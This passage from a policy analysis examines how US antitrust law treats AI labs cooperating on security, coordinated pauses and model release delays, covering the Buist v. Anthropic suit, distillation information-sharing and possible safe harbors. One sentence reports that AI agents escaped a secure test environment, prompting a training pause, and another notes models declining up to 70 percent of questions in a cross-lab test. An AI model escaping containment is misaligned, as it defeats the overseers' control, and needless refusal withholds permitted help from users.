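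Clause 4 does not easily fit this exception, because Lab B can train and sell a model without Lab A's help, whereas a football team needs an opponent. Felstead mentions one other way out of the per se rule, judges' inexperience with an arrangement, but in *Board of Regents* the Court expressly said that it was not relying on inexperience. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), it had applied the per se rule to doctors who agreed on maximum fees, even though courts had seen few antitrust cases about medicine. The labs would therefore have to show that the restraint is new, not just the industry. They could say that no court has judged a temporary halt that starts when one firm fails a security check. This might well persuade a judge to hear the labs' evidence, although a plaintiff would answer that firms have always had reasons for making less.

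### Harm to people who never bought anything

Courts trust competition because sellers have to improve or lose dissatisfied customers. The best argument for treating AI differently is that most victims of a stolen model would not be the lab's customers, so they could not punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Felstead thinks that because these risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders, a court might judge a monitored pause with a defined trigger more charitably.

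The safety argument for an agreement is stronger for AI because the possible harm is larger. When a bridge collapses, the victims can sue and the state can take away the engineer's licence, and other engineers learn from both. The engineers' ban therefore added little to the protection ordinary law already gave. After a large enough AI disaster, no company could pay the damages, and lessons learned afterwards would come too late for most of the people affected.

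But the Supreme Court also considered harm to outsiders in 1978. People who drive over a bridge did not hire its engineer, and the opinion mentions harm to the public at large. The Court said that judges should not protect the public by giving manufacturers monopoly privileges. It had taken a similar view in *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972), where it said that only Congress may give up competition in one part of the economy for gains in another. A trial judge who accepted the labs' argument would have to explain why the law should treat a very large harm to outsiders differently from a moderate one, and then decide how large the harm must be to qualify.

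One appeals court, the Third Circuit, was more flexible in *United States v. Brown University* (1993). The eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and shared information about students admitted by more than one of them. MIT defended the practice in court, and the Third Circuit told the trial judge to consider its claims that the agreement let poorer students attend and improved education for everyone. The parties settled before a court decided whether those claims justified the agreement. MIT had presented these effects as benefits to its customers, the students. Labs that followed its example would have a stronger case if they showed that holding back a model gives customers such as hospitals and banks safer models than if they argued that it protects the world.

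### The smog case

Courts also have reason to be wary because competitors can use safety cooperation to avoid paying for safety. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had been researching pollution controls jointly since the 1950s and had agreed to share the resulting patents free of charge. The arrangement seemed to serve the public, since Los Angeles had severe smog and no company could keep a useful invention from the others.

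According to the government, the companies had also agreed that none would install a control until all were ready. It alleged that they could have fitted 1962 models nationwide with a device to reduce fumes from the engine's crankcase, but agreed to wait until 1963. It also said that they told California officials they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved exhaust devices made by other companies, and the carmakers then supplied their own for the 1966 models.

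The carmakers denied wrongdoing and settled *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* later in 1969. The settlement banned them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and required them to license existing patents without royalties. No court decided whether the allegations were true, so the case is more a warning about incentives than a precedent. If one carmaker had fitted a good device early, regulators would have known that the others could do it too, and all would have had to pay for it.

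European carmakers did something similar decades later. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies could have cleaned exhaust better than the law required but had agreed not to compete on it. The Commission told them that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a common design for the tank's filler neck.

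In the AI version, the three labs would jointly test a system that stops any single employee from copying weights. It works but slows researchers down by 5 percent. If the labs agree to introduce it on the same day, the slowest of them sets the date. They may then tell a regulator that nobody can introduce it sooner, and no competitor will have shown otherwise. A pact could avoid this by setting only a minimum and stating that any lab may adopt stronger protection at any time. Clause 4 should say the same about security repairs, so that a lab that finishes its own repairs early can use them without waiting for permission.

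### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The most detailed proposal for joint pauses comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). As Felstead summarises it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at designing cyberattacks.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops work on similar models and does not publish related research.
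3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models and related publications.
4. The developers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes when the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Step 3 raises most of the antitrust problems, because one company's test result stops another company's product. It also depends on which models count as similar. If Lab A's general-purpose model is good at hacking power stations, Lab B's coding assistant might or might not count as similar, and Lab A would benefit commercially from a broad definition. The ban on publishing is a further restriction, since it could delay outside researchers who might find a remedy.

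Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What the labs commit to | Felstead's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing. Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little concern |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses if its own model or another lab's model fails | In between, with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
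| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract with one another to commission tests, report failures and pause | Considerable, with a real chance of per se treatment |
| Pausing requirement | A law orders the pause | No violation |

Labs already pause training on their own. In September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents escaped from a secure test environment. OpenAI didn't need anyone's consent to pause, but its competitors could continue training.

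With a mutual auditor, no lab signs anything with a competitor. Felstead is still cautious because the labs' promises work together like a single restraint, but thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason. *Interstate Circuit*, the case about the cinema manager's letter to eight film distributors, shows how separate dealings with one party can add up to a conspiracy. If Lab B signs with the auditor only because it knows that A and C are signing the same terms, a plaintiff could argue that the labs agreed with each other through the auditor. An auditor that pauses a lab only when that lab's own model fails would carry much less antitrust risk.

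Clause 4 belongs in the third row, and it is harder to defend than the scheme Alaga and Schuett designed. In their scheme, Lab B pauses a model that may have the same dangerous ability as Lab A's. Under clause 4, Lab B holds back a model because Lab A has a security problem, even if Lab B's own security is excellent.

### Buist v. Anthropic

A lawsuit may soon give a judge reason to consider these questions. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they are AI users in Florida and California who want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that *Buist v. Anthropic* makes a single claim under section 1: that the four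 companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and the replies to it as the acceptance. In the essay Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs point to his call for "industry-wide coordination" and his suggestion that labs could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". By their account, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman then wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward. Two days later Altman added that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

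The plaintiffs also describe preparations before September, saying that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. They cite a July statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which appears to be the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition, which urged Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development.

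All of this comes from public statements and press reports. Stan reports that the plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs do not say that the companies' safety fears are fake. They use the waiver request as evidence of intent and point out that Congress has passed no exemption and no agency has ordered a slowdown.

The plaintiffs' claim of harm is unusual because no subscription price rose. Levine explains that they call the harm a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Subscribers pay for access to the best current model and for a stream of improvements, so if the improvements slow down by agreement, the same monthly fee buys less. The plaintiffs are asking for a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages. If a jury found that the slowdown made a $20 subscription worth $1 less per month for six months, the loss across 10 million subscribers would be $60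 million, and trebling would make it $180 million.

### How the companies might defend themselves

None of the four companies had answered the complaint by 3 October, according to Levine, so the defences below are inferences from the case law.

The companies' best defence is probably that they made no agreement. "I agree with Dario" can mean that Altman shares an opinion, and under *Twombly* a complaint needs facts that suggest more than that. In the statements the complaint cites, no one says how much slower any company will go, for how long, or what happens to a company that speeds up. Altman committed only to the first step of Amodei's plan, which puts outside evaluators inside each lab, and a lab can admit evaluators without delaying anything. The plaintiffs' answer is that the working group met privately for weeks, which is a typical plus factor. Those meetings help the companies if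 they covered testing methods, but the companies could lose the case if someone proposed dates for holding back a model.

OpenAI's policy chief named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the company's partners, which also helps SpaceXAI's case. A three-word post from Musk is weak evidence that SpaceXAI joined any agreement.

Winning on this point would not protect the companies from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a public call with analysts to propose terms for ending a price war with the company's only competitor. The commission did not claim that the competitor had agreed.

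**Petitioning.** The July petition and the waiver request both went to the government, so the *Noerr* doctrine should keep the plaintiffs from winning damages for them. They could still be used as evidence. In a footnote in *Pennington*, the Supreme Court said that a judge may admit evidence of lobbying if it helps to show the purpose of other conduct and is not unfairly prejudicial. To exclude that evidence, the companies would have to persuade the judge that a jury might punish them for lobbying, or that law-abiding companies ask for permission.

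Levine reports that the plaintiffs concede the alleged slowdown has not yet affected any product, since the companies take months to develop a model. This badly weakens their claim for damages, which requires a loss that has already happened. An injunction requires only a threatened loss, and the plaintiffs say the agreement has already changed what the companies invest in and when they plan to release models. To prove damages later, they would have to show how fast the models would have improved without the agreement, and an expert would have trouble separating its effect from that of a chip shortage or a failed training run.

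If the companies did agree on something, they would call it a safety programme with incidental effects on speed. The plaintiffs would reply that slowing down was the whole point, and cite *Board of Regents*. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would face *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The plaintiffs have made that case harder to avoid by accepting that each company may slow down alone and by not disputing that the fears are sincere. The remaining question is whether competitors may agree to compete less because they honestly think competition is dangerous, and the Supreme Court held in *Professional Engineers* that they may not.

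Safety could still matter when the judge chooses a remedy. A court considering an injunction must weigh the public interest, so a judge who found the agreement illegal might hesitate to order a company to release a model that its own engineers thought unsafe. The companies could still owe damages for the delay.

The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December. News outlets had reported no ruling by 5 December, but companies often file or postpone their first response without press coverage.

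### A hold after a single breach

The agreement alleged in *Buist* has no particular trigger and no end date. Clause 4 is narrower because it takes effect when a lab fails a security check and ends when the problem is repaired. Labs would rather defend the narrower promise, but how much its limits help them depends on why the other two labs have to stop.

Suppose Lab A discovers that an intruder has used a flaw in its access software to copy files. Lab A can act alone to delay its own release until it has repaired the flaw, and it probably should.

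Lab B may use the same software. A warning from Lab A gives Lab B its own reason to check its systems before launching a model on 10 March. If Lab B finds the same flaw, it can decide to delay the launch without having promised anyone that it would.

Lab C uses different software and finds nothing wrong, but Clause 4 still requires it to wait for Lab A. The delay does not make Lab C's model any safer. Its main effect is that Lab A loses no customers while it repairs its systems. The clause therefore removes one of the few commercial penalties for bad security, and it makes customers wait. The labs could plausibly argue that Lab A will report a breach more readily if doing so does not lose it customers to rivals, and that Labs B and C would press Lab A to finish quickly. A court applying the rule of reason would ask why the labs could not encourage honest reporting in some other way, such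 as by keeping reports confidential.

The labs can better justify a delay caused by closing their shared testing facility. If an intruder gets into the facility, all three labs have good reason to stop using it, and any model waiting for a test there will be late. A rule that closes the facility until an independent auditor declares it safe is a restraint ancillary to a joint project. Each lab would remain free to test its model elsewhere and release it.

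A redrafted clause 4 could therefore require a lab to delay a model only if the lab's own check shows that the fault affects it, and let an independent auditor confirm the result. The delay could end automatically after 14 days unless the auditor found that the danger remained. This is still an agreement about when competitors may sell their products, and no court has approved one like it. These limits would at least help the labs' lawyers defend the agreement as something other than an attempt to reduce competition.

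### What a ruling in Buist would decide

The first ruling in *Buist* will probably be on a motion to dismiss, and it may contain very little about safety. If the judge finds that the public statements do not amount to an agreement, labs will learn how freely their executives can praise one another's proposals, but not whether a signed pact would be legal. A dismissal for lack of injury would be even less useful, because the plaintiffs could sue again once a product was late.

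If the judge lets the case continue, the ruling will mean only that the allegations are plausible. It would still change behaviour, because the companies would have to hand over messages from the working group, and lawyers at other labs would reconsider whether their labs should attend the next meeting.

A decision on which test applies would be far more valuable. If the court held that an agreed slowdown is illegal per se, clause 4 would have almost no chance without a statute. If it chose the rule of reason, it would have to decide whether preventing harm to outsiders counts as a justification, which would give labs a modern answer to the argument about strangers. Either ruling would bind other courts only if the Ninth Circuit adopted it on appeal, and then only in the western states it covers. The companies may also settle long before then, as defendants facing treble damages often do,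 and leave the question as it stood after the engineers' case.

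## Whether antitrust fear really blocks cooperation, and what past exemptions achieved

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* accuse four companies of cooperating too closely. Supporters of a safe harbor say labs cooperate too little because their lawyers stop them. Rivalry and secrecy could also explain why labs tell each other so little. Congress needs to know which explanation is right, because an exemption can remove a legal risk but can't make a lab want to describe its weaknesses to a competitor.

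### The testimony on distillation

The best public evidence of antitrust fear concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. A single lab may struggle to spot it. Suppose a copier needs three million answers, so it opens 1,000 accounts at each of three labs and sends 1,000 questions from each account. Each lab sees only a third of the traffic, and no single account looks unusual. If the labs compared where the accounts connect from and what questions they receive, they might realise that one operator runs all 3,000 accounts.

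On 4 June 2026, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told a House subcommittee that the information needed to counter distillation was scattered across many companies (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). He also said that antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members wary of discussing how to identify distillation and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. When the chairman asked about antitrust law, Meserole said there was "a lack of clarity about what actually can be done".

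Antitrust case law gives the labs a reason to treat those two discussions differently. When labs compare signs that someone is copying a model, they are exchanging technical information, which courts would judge under the rule of reason. Countering the copying could mean agreeing to close the same accounts, refuse the same resellers or delay the same kind of model. A plaintiff could call an agreement on accounts or resellers a group boycott and an agreed delay an output restriction. A competent lawyer might well have told the members to stop at comparing signs, as they did.

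Meserole was under oath and describing his own organisation. But he gave no example in either answer of a plan that a lawyer had rejected, so it is hard to know what the members would have done if the law had been clearer.

In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were already sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) notes that the same report described the companies as unsure how much they could lawfully share. Legal doubt seems to have limited this exchange without preventing it.

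A lab can also act alone. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told the subcommittee that in January Google had taken down a network of home internet connections. More than 500 threat actors had been using it for purposes including distillation and hiding their location.

It is unclear how much harm the labs' caution has done. Meserole said foreign models once took 12 to 18 months to match American ones and now take about four to six, and he thought distillation was part of the reason. Just Security also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found a smaller change in cyber skills, where open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Neither comparison separates the effect of distillation from that of the copiers' own research or better chips. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges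 policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict AI models because of it.

### Who gains from each claim

The Forum's six members would benefit commercially from stopping distillation, because copied models compete with theirs at lower prices. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) describes the Forum as industry-supported and notes its policy against lobbying. Meserole promises not to advocate specific measures, but he asks for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation. An antitrust exemption would not solve any export control problem.

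The off-the-record remarks that Just Security relies on are harder to weigh, because readers can't check how many lab employees blamed their lawyers or what those employees had wanted to share. The article calls antitrust fear a central factor but concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Antitrust is also a convenient excuse, since a manager who doesn't want to help a competitor can blame the legal department without offending anyone.

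In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share cybersecurity threat information because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies had little to gain by exaggerating how much companies feared them, so their finding makes similar reports from AI labs more believable. It doesn't show how much more the companies would have shared with different advice.

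Some of the other evidence is less independent than it looks. ICLE argues that the main harm is the collaboration lost when firms narrow, delay or abandon joint projects. Its two AI examples are the Bloomberg report and Felstead's argument about a joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers who see the same examples in several policy papers may think that researchers found the problem separately.

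People who dismiss the labs' fears have interests too. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, called the largest labs' requests "a cartel by another name" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Gomez may be right, but Cohere would have to compete under any standards those labs wrote together.

Labs have reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to antitrust. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, supported sharing threat intelligence to counter distillation in her testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (Toner, 2026). She also warned that labs must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks from governments and the public. Section 1 does not stop a lab from publishing a safety finding on its own, so fear of antitrust law is unlikely to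 be the reason if a lab tells neither the public nor the government.

### What labs have done without an exemption

The Forum announced its members' information-sharing agreement three months after the agencies withdrew their collaboration guidelines in December 2024. This suggests that legal uncertainty is not the main obstacle to cooperation, since the withdrawal should otherwise have slowed it.

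In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum said its legal arrangements protected intellectual property and ensured antitrust compliance. It also planned to try sharing with frontier companies that weren't members. The timing doesn't prove that the guidelines were unimportant, because models were also becoming more dangerous, which gave labs more reason to cooperate.

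In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went further and tested each other's models. Anthropic ran its safety tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. The companies published the results in August. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in some of OpenAI's tests for made-up facts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse.

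Each company had let a competitor look for faults in its products and publish what it found. But they tested only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased ones for fear of regulators. Commercial secrecy would explain this equally well, since a competitor testing an unreleased model would see what customers will soon be able to buy.

That same summer, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Rivalry clearly limited what the two companies would do for each other, but they kept safety testing separate from it.

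In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind and said it saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited airlines as a precedent. American airlines, manufacturers and unions have studied the causes of accidents together since the late 1990s through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, which the team attributes partly to its work. But the Federal Aviation Administration helps lead that group, while the three labs' talks appear to have been private.

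The labs' talks show that antitrust fear did not stop all contact between them. Lehane also had reason to sound confident, because plaintiffs can use a request for an exemption as evidence, as they did with Amodei's in *Buist*. Lehane and Amodei could both be right about the law if Lehane meant sharing test methods and Amodei meant agreeing on a speed limit.

In these examples, the labs exchanged information about outside attackers and faults in models, but none warned a competitor about an employee. The examples are therefore little evidence of whether labs would use clause 1 of the example pact to name a suspected thief. If they have never done so, the reason could be defamation law or embarrassment as easily as antitrust.

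### Sharing under the 2015 cybersecurity law

Supporters often cite the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a model for AI. The most detailed figures on its results cover Automated Indicator Sharing, a system the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2016 to pass threat information between government and companies.

The system grew at first. By the end of 2018 it had 219 non-federal and 33 federal participants, an increase of 142 percent since 2016, according to Defense Daily. The total reached 304 in 2020 but fell to 135 in 2022, the lowest since 2017, The Record reports. The number of threat indicators that participants shared fell even faster, by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, according to FedScoop.

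The antitrust exemption was in force throughout, so it cannot by itself explain both the growth and the collapse. The agency running the system blamed the collapse partly on a federal partner that had stopped sending data because of security concerns. The department's inspector general also criticised the agency for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors.

The information was often not very useful because the indicators lacked the context that companies needed to act on them. DHS OIG (2020), the inspector general's report on the system's early years, recommended getting participants to share more, completing system upgrades and hiring staff for training and outreach. DHS OIG (2022) again found limited progress on quality. According to Defense Daily's *Industry Reps Say DHS Can Improve Quality, Timeliness Of Cyber Threat Information*, industry representatives told a House panel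 that private participation was low because the information came too late and lacked context. One of them, Robert Mayer of the trade association USTelecom, said companies weigh the benefits of sharing against its costs.

These figures are still a poor test of the exemption. The system did not exist before the law, so there is no earlier count to compare them with. It also sends information through the government, whereas antitrust risk arises mainly when competitors deal with each other directly. Direct sharing between companies could have grown a lot while the government's system shrank.

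Some companies were sharing threat information before the law passed. American banks have exchanged threat reports through an industry centre since 1999. In 2014 four competing security companies, Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, formed the Cyber Threat Alliance, after the agencies had issued their policy statement but before the exemption existed. Existing law and some guidance seem to have been enough for companies that were keen to share, though more cautious ones may have needed the statute.

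The Act's lapse in late 2025 tested more directly whether companies depended on the exemption to share information. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, saw little change in sharing. But companies had little reason to dismantle systems they had already built if they expected Congress to renew the law soon.

### Research ventures since 1984

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act should be easier to evaluate because companies must notify the government to get its full protection. Congress passed the first version in 1984. According to the National Science Foundation, new registrations of research ventures peaked at 115 in 1995, then fell by more than half within a few years.

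The rise in registrations doesn't by itself show that legal protection encouraged joint research, because federal grants for such projects, through the Advanced Technology Program, also peaked in the mid-1990s. Registrations leave out ventures that never notified the government and include some that would have gone ahead without the Act.

Joint research can reduce the total amount that companies spend on research. American chipmakers formed the Sematech research consortium in 1987 with federal funding. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that it reduced its members' combined research and development spending by about $300 million a year. Members may have saved money by not repeating each other's experiments, but they may also have felt less pressure to compete on research, which would worry a court considering a joint project among AI labs.

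*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, by Eric Helland and Michelle Sovinsky, looks for signs of collusion using a 1993 policy change. That year, the Justice Department made it easier for the first cartel member who confessed to escape prosecution. This made secret price fixing riskier without making joint research less useful, so companies that wanted only to do research should have kept joining ventures at the same rate. Instead, the estimated probability of joining fell by 34 percent among telecommunications firms, 33 percent among computer and semiconductor makers and 27 percent among oil refiners.

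Their result suggests that some companies had valued the ventures partly as cover for collusion. But it is only an estimate, and total registrations kept rising until 1995, so its reliability depends heavily on how well the economists separated the effect of the policy change from other influences. A testing facility shared by three labs would also give their staff regular chances to talk about prices and release dates. The labs could reduce that risk by sending only technical staff and having a lawyer approve each agenda.

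### Older exemptions and entrenched firms

The Antitrust Modernization Commission reviewed about 30 statutory exemptions for its 2007 report. It found that some dated from a period when antitrust enforcement was less tolerant of useful cooperation, while others sacrificed consumers' interests to benefit a few firms. It recommended that Congress give new exemptions an expiry date, so that supporters would have to justify renewing them. The report mainly reviewed law and policy, and did not measure what prices or output would have been without each exemption.

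Trucking is a well-documented case of what worries Ferguson, barriers to entry combined with antitrust immunity. A 1935 law generally required a new interstate trucking company to get a federal licence and show that the public needed its service, and existing companies could dispute that need. In 1948 Congress also let truckers set rates jointly, under federal supervision, without antitrust liability. A customer who disliked the agreed rate could not easily find a new company willing to charge less.

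Congress loosened both the licensing and immunity rules in 1980. The number of licensed carriers more than doubled by 1990, according to the economist Thomas Gale Moore. He also found that rates for full truckloads fell by about 25 percent after inflation between 1977 and 1982, a period that began just before regulators started relaxing the rules. A recession contributed to the drop. Because Congress changed both rules together, we can't tell from these figures how much harm the immunity did alone.

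Some exemptions have smaller effects. In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office expected that a bill to end health insurers' exemption for price fixing and similar conduct would not significantly change premiums, because state laws already banned much of the same conduct. An exemption for AI labs limited to security alerts might also do little harm, especially if labs could already share most of those alerts legally, though that would also limit its benefits.

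How far the trucking case applies to AI depends on what Congress exempts. A law allowing joint delays would be closer to the trucking exemption, since it would let competitors decide together what customers can buy and when. A law on security alerts would have more in common with the 2015 Act, whose recorded problem was that companies shared too little useful information.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

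The most useful evidence would be a record of every proposal to cooperate with another lab, including who rejected it and why. If lawyers rejected 30 of 50 proposals over antitrust concerns and executives dropped five, antitrust law would look like the main obstacle. If lawyers rejected five and executives dropped 30 to protect trade secrets, an exemption would achieve much less.

The count would miss ideas that employees never raised because they expected a refusal. Investigators could ask about those in a confidential survey, and could also compare how labs behave when the legal risk differs.

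| Comparison | Result expected if antitrust is the main obstacle | Result expected if rivalry or secrecy is |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the government and reports to competitors | Labs tell the government much more | Labs withhold the same facts from both |
| Proposals before and after clear guidance | Lawyers approve more, and the projects go ahead | Lawyers approve more, but executives still refuse |
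| Technical warnings and agreed delays | Labs share warnings but avoid delays | Labs avoid both when either would cost them customers |
| Labs with cautious lawyers and labs with bolder ones | The bolder labs cooperate more | Labs with less to lose commercially cooperate more |

Investigators would have to limit the first comparison to facts with little commercial value, such as a flaw in widely used software, because a lab may trust the government with a secret that it would never give a competitor.

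Labs can usually keep their lawyers' advice confidential under attorney-client privilege, even in a lawsuit. The plaintiffs in *Buist* might obtain messages from the companies' working group but still not learn which ideas the lawyers had blocked. A lab could give up the privilege, but that might expose damaging advice on other subjects. The Forum could avoid this by asking its members how many ideas their lawyers blocked each year and publishing the totals without names or legal reasoning. An independent auditor should check the totals, since the members might want Congress to see a large number.

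Labs could test whether antitrust fear blocks cooperation by asking the Justice Department for a business review of a narrow plan to counter distillation. If the department approved the plan and the labs then used it, that would be good evidence that legal doubt had held them back. If they still did nothing after approval, Congress would have less reason to think an exemption would change their behaviour.

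## How existing and proposed safe harbors would treat a security pact

Labs A, B and C could seek several kinds of legal protection for the example pact, some available now and others only if Congress acts. A research statute can reduce the damages a plaintiff wins, a Justice Department letter states only that agency's current intentions, and an exemption can defeat the claim itself. No tool available today would reliably protect all four clauses, and the hiring ban in clause 2 would get the least protection from almost every one.

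### The research and standards statutes

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, including in suits under state antitrust laws. If the companies also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff who wins can collect only its actual loss, with interest and legal costs, instead of treble damages.

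Suppose the three labs unlawfully turn a start-up away from their testing facility, and the start-up proves it lost $10 million in contracts. The labs would ordinarily owe $30 million, but they would owe $10 million if their notice described the facility and its entry rules. The notice would make a larger proportional difference to Lab C if Labs A and B had each settled for $3 million. Lab C would then owe the remaining $24 million without the notice and $4 million with it.

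The facility fits the Act well, because the Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks that labs which jointly design safety tests or share technical benchmarks would probably qualify. Sharing the facility's technical findings should qualify too. But an alert that names an engineer is not research information in any ordinary sense, and the definition includes nothing like an agreement not to hire someone.

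Clause 4 has a worse problem, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets or provides its products, and a joint hold-back is almost exactly that kind of agreement. The Act also guarantees the rule of reason only to people "making or performing a contract", which leaves out informal contact between researchers.

In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that develop standards. When a qualifying body writes a standard or checks whether products meet it, courts apply the rule of reason, and the body can limit its liability to single damages by giving notice. It must have open and balanced procedures, with a right of appeal, so a private group of three labs would not qualify. Felstead suggests that an independent auditor shared by the labs might. Even then, the labs themselves would not be covered, because Congress excluded companies that take part in a standards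 body from the definition. If Lab A rigged a standard, the body could limit its own liability to single damages, but Lab A would still face treble damages.

### Business review letters

In a business review, the Justice Department says that it does not currently intend to sue, declines to state its intentions, or says that it will sue. Felstead suggests that labs may have avoided requesting a review because a refusal to answer would add to the uncertainty and make them fear an investigation.

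A favorable answer states only the department's present intention not to act, which a federal court held in *United States v. Grinnell* does not amount to future immunity. The department also considers only conduct that has not started, and it normally publishes the request along with its answer. Publication would be a minor drawback for a technical alert system, but a request about clause 2 would give every listed engineer's lawyer a description of the ban.

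The delay is partly a matter of priorities. In March 2020 the department and the FTC said they would aim to answer proposals about Covid-19 and public health within seven days of receiving the information they needed. They could set the same goal for AI security proposals without a new law. A week is still too long to wait during a break-in, so the labs should ask the department to review their procedure for sending alerts rather than each alert.

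Clause 1 has the best chance of approval, since the department cleared a similar programme for power companies in 2000. The department could also clear clause 3 if the labs added open membership, written reasons and appeals. It would probably not clear clause 2, because in January 2025 it warned that agreements not to hire may be crimes. Clearing clause 4 would mean approving an output restriction, which the department normally treats as illegal per se.

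### Voluntary agreements for national defense

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 could protect more of the pact than either of these tools, because it is not limited to research or information sharing. It lets the President consult companies and approve voluntary agreements that "help provide for the national defense". Companies that carry out such an agreement get a defence to antitrust claims, including criminal charges and claims under similar state laws. Felstead mentions the section only as a subject for future research.

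The government has to start the process. The President, or an official acting with the President's authority, must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. Officials then develop the agreement with the companies and supervise their meetings. The Attorney General must also find in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. An agreement expires after five years.

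During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Even in an emergency, the process took about three months, from a public meeting in May 2020 to the agreement taking effect in August. That is too slow for responding to a single theft, but labs could set up a standing agreement for later incidents.

Clause 4 might qualify if, for example, the government wanted the labs to delay models that could help attack power stations. The Attorney General would probably not make the necessary finding for clause 2, because the labs could instead share verified records of theft and let each lab make its own hiring decisions. Politics is the larger obstacle for the whole pact. The administration called the industry's request for an exemption "moat-digging" in October, Law360 reported, so it is unlikely to sponsor a broad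 agreement for the same companies.

### Self-regulation under a public agency

Congress could also let the industry regulate itself under government supervision. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends a supervised process for writing AI safety standards, market rewards for companies that exceed them, and ongoing compliance checks. Its two American models are the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes blackout-prevention rules under a federal energy regulator.

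The securities model is an example of how a form of clause 2 could be lawful. When a broker leaves a firm, the firm must tell FINRA why within 30 days, and other firms can see the record. FINRA can bar a broker who steals from clients from working for any member firm. The broker gets a hearing and can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court, rights that an engineer on the labs' list would not have.

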